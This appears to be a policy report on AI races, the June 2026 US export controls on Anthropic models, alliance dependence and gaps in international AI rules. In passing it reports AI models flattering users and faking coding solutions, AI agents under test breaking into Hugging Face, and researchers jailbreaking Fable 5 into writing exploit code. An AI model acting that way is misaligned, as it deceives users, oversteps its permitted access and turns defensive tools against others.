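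*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading company gets ahead of that research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low and slow to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

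In this model, unlike RAND's, speed benefits both companies because they earn more if both advance. If racing made their profits grow by 20% a year and keeping pace with safety research cut this to 10%, they would both prefer the slower pace only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. This threshold is high because the companies count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted its citizens' lives would accept much less risk, but still too much if it ignored deaths in other countries.

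### Would a faster race be safer?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the collection by her and her colleagues that if a race cannot be avoided, it might be better to finish it quickly. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. Each may see its rivals' defensive preparations as a threat and respond in kind, a pattern known as the *security dilemma*. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between 1945 and 1962.

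Kreps wants development to be transparent as well as fast. Others should be able to see a project's test results and roughly how much compute it uses, though governments would not have to publish their models. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. She concedes that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that discloses its progress may fall behind one that does not.

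Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is a danger in its own right because competitors cut corners. The leading companies' policies allow them to relax safeguards if others do. Outside testers once had months to examine some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and coding tools went on sale despite a tendency to fake solutions. These are fairly minor failures by companies, but Brundage expects the stakes to rise as governments adopt the same systems for national security.

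Kreps's case depends on how much time a faster race would save. Suppose each year of ambiguity carries a 2% risk of war. Shortening the period from ten years to five would cut the total risk from about 18% to 10%, which might justify some extra accidents. Shortening it from two years to one would cut the risk only from 4% to 2%. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts published since then are much closer to Brundage's, and on those timelines a faster race would save little ambiguous time.

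Models of AI races differ on whether transparency reduces risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because each can see how much caution it must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh found instead that slowing down together is harder when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds.

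The difference seems to come from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their level of caution once, so they can use information about their rivals only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react to what they see, so information also deters cheating. The second assumption is more realistic for states that watch each other for years. It supports the part of Kreps's proposal that calls for openness, which governments could adopt without speeding up AI development.

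### What one company's delay achieved

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the training of its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The delay applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and was to last at least six weeks. In a statement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

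In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the length of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and its competitors did not have to stop. The estimate shows how little one competitor can slow a race by acting alone, even with the most capable model on the market. It does not measure what Anthropic may have gained in security, and the company's example could influence others.

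A government could do more than a company because it could stop every developer on its territory. But Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so China might catch up within a year if the United States halted all its AI companies.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

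Their dispute is partly about whether Chinese leaders think the harm outweighs the gain from speed. If they do, an American pause could give them the confidence to hold back too. If not, they would use the pause to catch up. The United States might be able to find out by pausing briefly and resuming before it lost its whole lead, but only if it could see what Chinese developers were doing in the meantime.

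## What does dependence on an ally's AI do to an alliance?

Few members of a loosely allied order have any chance of building the most advanced AI themselves. Most will get it from the leading state, which many already rely on for military protection. Alliance theories from the Cold War explain much of how this dependence affects an alliance. The United States provided a test case in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two of the world's best models.

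### Abandonment, entrapment and who pays

Besides entrapment in a partner's conflict, an ally fears *abandonment*, the partner's failure to give the help it promised. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) argued that reducing one of these risks usually increases the other. A government can keep its ally by promising more support, but the ally may then take more risks and draw it into a war. If the government promises less, the ally has a reason to seek other partners.

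The ally that needs the other less has more bargaining power. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France strengthened that alliance by increasing its own commitment. Britain, however, needed France more than France needed it, and France got the British to promise more.

Snyder also distinguished direct dependence, in which a state needs its ally's forces to defend itself, from indirect dependence, in which it could defend itself alone but would suffer if an enemy took over the ally. In the Cold War, Western Europe depended directly on the United States, which depended only indirectly on Western Europe. He noted that a vague commitment gives a state more influence over its ally, while a firm one better deters the enemy. A leading state therefore has some reason to keep its commitments vague.

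Allies also share costs unevenly. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser treated an alliance's defence as a public good, since American forces that deter an attack on NATO protect Belgium whether or not Belgium helps pay. They concluded that alliances spend too little overall and that the larger members pay more than their share.

Suppose a large state has an income of 100 and ten small allies have 10 each. Each would spend 4% of its income on defence if it were alone, and the value of an extra unit of defence halves whenever the alliance's total doubles. The large state buys 4 units. A small state would have bought 0.4 for itself, but it already enjoys ten times that, so it buys none. Yet the eleven states together would do best with 8 units. (Real small allies do spend money on defence, partly because their forces also do things that benefit only them, such as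 patrolling their own coasts.)

AI differs from deterrence because its owner can exclude particular users. The United States cannot easily protect Belgium's neighbours from invasion while leaving Belgium exposed, but it could switch off a model for Belgium alone. It could use this power to make free riders contribute, and they would have a new form of abandonment to worry about.

### How often have allies kept their promises?

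Researchers have tried to measure abandonment by counting how often states helped their allies in war, but their results vary widely. Two studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured 27% and 23% of commitments. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found about 75%, and *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) found 50% for 1816 to 2003.

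Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a promise. Leeds and her colleagues reached their high figure by checking whether each war triggered the specific terms of the treaty. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach but added the years after 1945, when the record was much worse. They found that allies honoured defence pacts alone in 41% of cases over the whole period and in about 14% (6 of 43) after 1945. In their data, the United States honoured none of its commitments after 1945.

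In *Measuring alliance reliability*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Storm (2023) examined this odd result and found only five American cases behind it. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, in which the United States had promised to defend both sides. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and the besieged islands held out, but the data record a broken promise because the United States did not join the fighting. Most American treaties promise only that each party will "act to meet the common danger", which need not mean going to war.

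The data also leave out the alliances that work best, because an alliance that deters every attack is never tested. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test in this sense, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Nieman and Gibler add that alliances in peaceful regions look reliable partly because nobody calls on them. NATO's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time it has invoked Article 5, does not count because the attackers were not a state.

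So none of these percentages is a good estimate of the chance that the United States would defend Estonia. Access to an AI model is easier to observe than an ally's willingness to fight, because users find out every day whether the supplier still provides the model.

### What AI changes in the bargain

AI will probably reduce the leading state's need for some of what allies now provide. Uncrewed vehicles can replace some allied troops, and software can replace some of the analysts who translate intercepted messages. Bases are harder to replace, since drones still need somewhere nearby to land and refuel.

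The leading state will need its allies more for other things. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that no credible export control regime for frontier AI can work without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because of their place in the chip industry. Allies with cheap energy can host data centres. Some allies also have data that no company can buy, such as a navy's recordings of Russian submarines. In Snyder's terms, the United States may come to depend on its allies more directly than it did in the Cold War, though more for its industry than for its defence.

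American leverage would take effect faster than that of its allies. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines to the United States and Taiwan, American data centres would keep running on the chips they have, and the shortage would take months or years to hurt. An American company can withdraw a model within hours. Allies might therefore do fairly well in a long dispute but badly in a short one, particularly if it came during a military crisis.

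### The cut-off of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. By June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among those countries.

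President Trump signed an executive order on AI the same day. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on sale to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

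The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers could still use its older models.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time an American government had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to around 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners", among others.

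Also on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were American organisations, many of which run critical infrastructure, and their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI's wide release came on 9 July. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that no government permission "is required or granted".

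### The government's reasons and the objections

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. DW reported that American officials feared foreign militaries and intelligence services could use such abilities. If the method had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, anyone could have used a tool for defending networks to attack them.

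Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision to Congress in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointing to the government's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers call the order unprecedented but accept that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

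Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor. It later tested the technique on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but others could check the claim, and the government never published its own evidence. If Anthropic is right, the ban cut allies off from a product without keeping the dangerous ability from China.

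Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet is an export. The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best answer, that a foreign company could copy the model through distillation. But export rules do not treat showing someone a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it. One provision in the letter concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the government also applied it to Canadians. An American company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

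Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The later limits on OpenAI suggest the government's worry about cyberattacks was at least partly genuine.

The procedure may worry allies more than the motive. The Commerce Department has long used private letters of this kind to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told Congress that such letters do not need the formal approval of the State and Defense departments. The United States could therefore cut off all its allies without formal approval from the departments that manage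 its alliances.

### What allies said and what they did

The G7 leaders met in France within days of the order. President Macron called for wider access to Mythos, and Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* warns that allies would then compete for a place on a list that Washington could change at will. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting produced nothing definite. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts asked the US government to lift the controls.

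After the controls ended, a Commission spokesperson said the EU wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos and was already using another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The United Arab Emirates wanted partners to help set the rules instead of having them "imposed" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). Neither response was a break with Washington, and the EU joined Pax Silica while the ban was in force.

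Allied governments and companies announced a good deal more than they changed.

| Response | How far it went |
| --- | --- |
| EU talks with the US on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity | A delegation discussed the scope and frequency of meetings |
| EU technological sovereignty package | Proposals for European AI tools and infrastructure |
| A "fully sovereign" British frontier model | Defence companies and others announced that they would design one |
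| French and German domestic intelligence agencies | Both replaced the American data company Palantir with another supplier |
| Guaranteed allied access to American models | No agreement |

The Palantir decisions are the only changes of supplier in the table, and the cut-off probably did not cause them. Intelligence agencies take a long time to choose software that holds their secrets, and France announced its choice in the same month as the ban. The German Marshall Fund treats the decisions as evidence of a direction Europe was already taking.

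NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Before the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official agenda to barely mention access to AI, though European officials were frustrated about it. Greenland, Iran and defence budgets caused more open conflict than access to AI did. Steptoe's *NATO's 2026 Ankara Summit Projects Conflict Rather Than Unity* describes the United States turning towards Asia and Europe taking over more of the alliance's daily management. Members had set a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence by 2035 before the cut-off, so the rise in budgets is not a response to it. The Istanbul Policy Center (2026) considers spending the money wisely a major task in itself.

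### Does the quick reversal show restraint?

The controls lasted only 18 days, and the United States has good reasons not to want a long ban. Its companies earn money abroad, and its government is trying to help them earn more. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a programme that will offer selected groups of companies financing, easier export licences and help in dealing with foreign governments. This support is worth less if customers expect to lose access to the product. The United States also depends on its allies' cybersecurity, because an attacker who gets into a European supplier can often reach its American customers.

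But allied governments seem to have had little to do with the reversal. The Commerce Department negotiated with Anthropic, which trained a new safeguard against the Amazon technique and promised the US government earlier access to future models and computing power for tests. Lutnick said the work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

Americans also wanted the models back, because Anthropic had switched them off for everyone. If the company could have checked nationality, American customers would have kept their access and had much less reason to complain. The government's exceptions for Mythos 5 support this, since they let American organisations back in first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A future ban could be easier to aim at foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access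 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and how to block them.

A cut-off can also be short because the weaker side gave in quickly. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which was not a treaty ally but relied heavily on that intelligence. The United States resumed sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

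Shared interests probably make a long ban on access for all allies unlikely, but they do much less to prevent a brief ban or a ban on a single country. The US government has kept the power to impose either. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily. Snyder's point about vague commitments suggests that a government has more influence over its allies when it can withdraw access at any time than when it has guaranteed access.

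Dependence can still be worthwhile for an ally that prepares for a cut-off. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year more to a ministry than the best alternative, but each year there is a 10% chance of a cut-off that would cost the ministry 150. Without a backup, the ministry loses an average of 5 a year by choosing the American model over the alternative. If a backup system costs 3 a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off to 20, the ministry gains an average of 5 a year instead.

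Many allies seem to be moving towards this kind of hedging. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would benefit from such hedging, told Axios that governments intend to work with American systems where they can and "build around what we can't". The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to gradually move its national security data to its own systems while European businesses keep using American ones.

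### Fighting alongside an ally's AI

Backups are harder to arrange for armed forces that have to fight together. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational command. The system combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find targets. If members replaced American software in their own armies, they would be less vulnerable to being cut off but might find it harder to exchange data with NATO's command.

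Sharing data is difficult even among allies, because a satellite image or an intercepted call can reveal how a government obtained it. AI makes sharing harder because a government can stop sending reports to an ally, but it cannot easily remove earlier reports from a model that the ally has already trained on them. An ally that receives a list of targets without the data behind it has to trust its partner's system or hold its fire. If it trusts the system, it could become involved in a strike that it would have refused with fuller information.

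In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States jointly operated a group of drones and ground vehicles in England to detect and track military targets. They retrained AI models during flight and exchanged them between countries. The trial suggested that sharing models this way is technically feasible. But these three allies are unusually close, and a short demonstration could not show whether commanders would trust a partner's model in a war.

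Gaps in capability have hampered allies before. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many European aircraft lacked radios that worked with American encryption, so crews sometimes had to use open channels that the enemy could hear. In a war fought with AI, a slower ally might not be able to follow the battle at all. The United States could then plan to fight without that ally, increasing its fear of abandonment, or ask it to accept an American system's decisions, increasing its fear of entrapment.

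Allies also have different rules for weapons that choose their own targets. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2018, Belgium's parliament called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In past coalitions, an officer from each country could refuse to let its forces attack a particular target. A faster system leaves that officer less time to refuse.

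Allies can keep cooperating despite such differences. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions lets its members fight alongside countries that still use them, and governments could write a similar clause for autonomous weapons.

Company policies and procurement rules can divide allies too. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using the company's models in their work for it. A European army could therefore adopt a model that its American partners on a joint project were not allowed to use.

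Access has been most uneven in cyber defence. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, tested Mythos while most European governments were still asking for it, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. NATO members share some networks, so an intruder who cannot break into an American system may get in through an ally's. Withholding its best defensive tools can therefore make the United States less safe, but sharing them with 31 other governments would give spies more chances to steal them.

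## Where are the gaps in international rules on AI, and why do they persist?

When the United States cut foreigners off from two AI models in June 2026, no international agreement on AI required it to warn its allies or hear their objections. Governments had made many agreements about AI by then, but most commit members to share information or discuss principles, and hardly any let one government hold another to a promise.

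### The rules in December 2026

The table covers the main bodies and agreements, including some that governments had only proposed or announced.

| Body or agreement | Members | Subject | Legal force | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Evidence on non-military AI | None | None needed, since it only writes reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Cooperation on non-military AI | None | None |
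| Council of Europe convention | Open to European and other states | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on states that ratify, once five have done so | Members report to one another |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Safety at first, later also investment and access | Declarations and voluntary promises | Companies' own reports |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founders, including the US, the EU, Britain and Japan | Ways of testing models | None | Joint tests, no inspections |
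| EU AI Act | 27 EU states, and foreign firms that sell there | Most civilian AI | Binding, with fines | Company documents and official tests |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China | Development and shared rules | Depends on a founding agreement | None in the original proposal |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Two | Risks, benefits and warnings | Political promise | None published |
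| UN talks on autonomous weapons | About 130 states | Weapons that choose their own targets | Undecided | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet negotiated | Not yet negotiated |

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's experts the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, 2026) predicted that the new bodies would produce agreement on scientific assessments and voluntary principles, but no binding limits on uses such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

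The first binding international treaty on AI is a convention from the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty leaves out national defence and exempts national security. Each country that joins can also decide whether to apply it directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, but is not obliged to carry out the treaty unless it ratifies it.

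The EU AI Act is much stronger. It applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to some whose systems run elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. An American company therefore faces a greater risk of penalties under the act than under any treaty its government has signed. But the act does not cover military AI either.

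The AI summits began in Britain in 2023, when the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign that summit's declaration. The AI safety institutes have kept working together on tests, though their network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

### What the United States and China agreed in September

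On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The two governments also held a dialogue on AI around the same time, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). American and Chinese officials had held an earlier dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

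President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Each government published a list of outcomes. The two passages on AI, quoted together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Both governments promised a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round by the end of November.

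Neither the US nor China has explained who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what should happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a channel is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries now plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

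Bessent expected the two sides to go further in November by exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Accounts of the meeting differ a good deal.

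| Account | AI in general | Military AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump, to reporters | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | No details |
| Bessent, on television | The two countries will go on competing | Humans should always be involved in decisions |
| China's written accounts | The two countries should keep AI under human control | Not mentioned |

China's English text, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the line about human control to Xi alone. It does say that "the two sides agreed" to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The longer Chinese version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on super intelligence, farm goods and energy. Neither version contains a promise about weapons.

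The account of that promise comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An AI that shot down a single drone on its own would break the first version of the promise but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find the pledge in any written statement from the talks.

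Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden had reached a better-documented agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. The Shenzhen pledge would cover far more weapons, but there is no written text to point to if China denies making it. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, calls it the "lowest imaginable bar for cooperation".

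### Talks on weapons and a British plan

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

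On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes most of the states that matter most, among them the United States, China, India and the EU. But it has no permanent staff and cannot compel its members to act.

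### Five kinds of gap

Some agreements lack major AI powers. Nearly 100 countries attended a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, where governments adopted a non-binding document calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it (Fortune, 2024). At the follow-up meeting in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the proposed principles, and the United States and China did not. Those two countries have most of the world's AI compute, so a declaration by everyone else covers little of the hardware, though it can still influence opinion.

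*Missing subjects* are matters that no rule addresses, such as whether a state must report an AI incident to other states. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers in many countries share models. The United States was the obvious state to give notice because both companies were based there, and any country whose citizens or companies had data at risk could have wanted that notice. But no AI agreement required the United States to notify anyone, and the channel with China did not exist yet.

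Older law offers some basis for a duty to warn other states of danger. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters, on the principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others. Lawyers disagree about how far this principle applies to software, and a government can warn only of dangers it knows about. The duty is much clearer in nuclear law. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring states to notify others if a release of radioactive material might affect them. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but this duty falls on companies rather than governments, the reports go to European authorities, and the duty may not cover models still in internal testing.

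The Shenzhen pledge is a case of *no verification*. If an officer approves 300 AI-selected targets an hour, a human is involved in every decision, but for only 12 seconds each. A foreign government could not tell this from careful review without seeing inside the command system, and inspectors with that access would learn military secrets. This puts such systems in what some arms-control scholars call a "dead zone". In Al Majalla's *Can technology save a world hurtling toward disorder?*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz says that an enemy that knew of a restraint in a military AI would look for a way to exploit it. Governments therefore have a reason to hide even the restraints they adopt.

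The development of frontier models is probably easier to check than weapons are. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on how companies develop and release these models can be verified, reported and independently audited. Large training runs need huge data centres, and auditors could examine a company's records without seeing military plans. Verification is lacking for weapons partly because of technical and military obstacles, but for commercial models mostly because governments have not tried it.

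A rule can also exist but have *no enforcement*. The WTO's rules against discrimination have an exception for national security. In December 2022 China filed a complaint there against American controls on chips, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to review national security decisions. A European government that wanted to challenge the model controls of June 2026 as discriminatory could have expected the same answer. If it had won anyway, the United States could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

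Finally, many *rules develop more slowly than the technology*. The experts on autonomous weapons have until about November 2028 to finish their text, and governments would then still have to adopt it. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI could outperform top experts well before then. Even if their date is wrong, the speed of Ukraine's drone build-up suggests that the drafters could easily fall behind.

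### Whose standard wins

Gaps can also persist when every government wants a rule but each prefers a different one. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that power largely decided such disputes over communications rules.

He compared issues on which states needed each other's cooperation with issues on which they didn't. Two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even powerful states needed an agreement on the radio spectrum, and poorer countries could use this to win a larger share of it. But a state with satellites could photograph other countries without their cooperation. Many governments wanted the right to refuse, but they never got it because the United States had the satellites.

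A change to the cartridge game from the start of the report shows the difference. In the original game, each side got 0 if the two chose differently. Suppose the choice is now between an American and a European safety test for AI models, and the United States still gets 2.5 if it uses its own test alone. It gets 3 if both use the American test and 2 if both use the European one, so it will use its own test whatever Europe does. Europe can then adopt the American test and get 2, or refuse and get 0.

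Europe's best reply is to reduce what the United States gains by going alone. If Europe bars models that have not passed its test, and the loss of sales cuts the American payoff from 2.5 to 1, either test could again become the common one. The AI Act works roughly like this, and companies sometimes apply European rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to release some of its models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Most countries have much smaller markets than the EU, so their position on AI is closer to that of the governments that objected to satellites.

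### Choosing the forum

Governments that expect a result they dislike in one organisation can take the subject to another, a practice called *forum shopping*. The arms conference in Geneva works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a text there. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

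Supporters of a ban could leave Geneva and write a treaty among themselves, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The landmine treaty filled a gap in the rules with a strict agreement that most countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. China is also trying to move the discussion of AI to a forum more favourable to itself, by proposing a world AI body that would probably be based in Shanghai.

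A powerful state can also keep its most valuable source of leverage out of every forum. The United States left chip controls out of the talks with China in September, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit its Commerce Department tightened them, including for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese users. Leaving the controls out of the talks made it easier to agree on an incident channel, because the two sides did not have to settle their hardest dispute first. It also removed the chance to trade chips, which China probably wants most, for inspections. As in Fearon's account of bargaining, a state that expects its lead to grow has little reason to settle early.

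### Companies and politics at home

Governments rely on AI companies for much of what they know about AI. In *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, Csernatoni (2026) observes that the companies still have considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. If a company does not tell its own government about an incident, that government has no information to share through a channel to Beijing.

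Disclosure has been especially rare in China. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, in which developers published safety reports for only 3.6%. That has begun to change, as Tencent released an 81-page document with its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations, and DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke thinks self-interest on each side, and exchanges between researchers and companies, may achieve more than an accord between leaders. This could spread good practice without a treaty, though companies can drop voluntary practices that become expensive.

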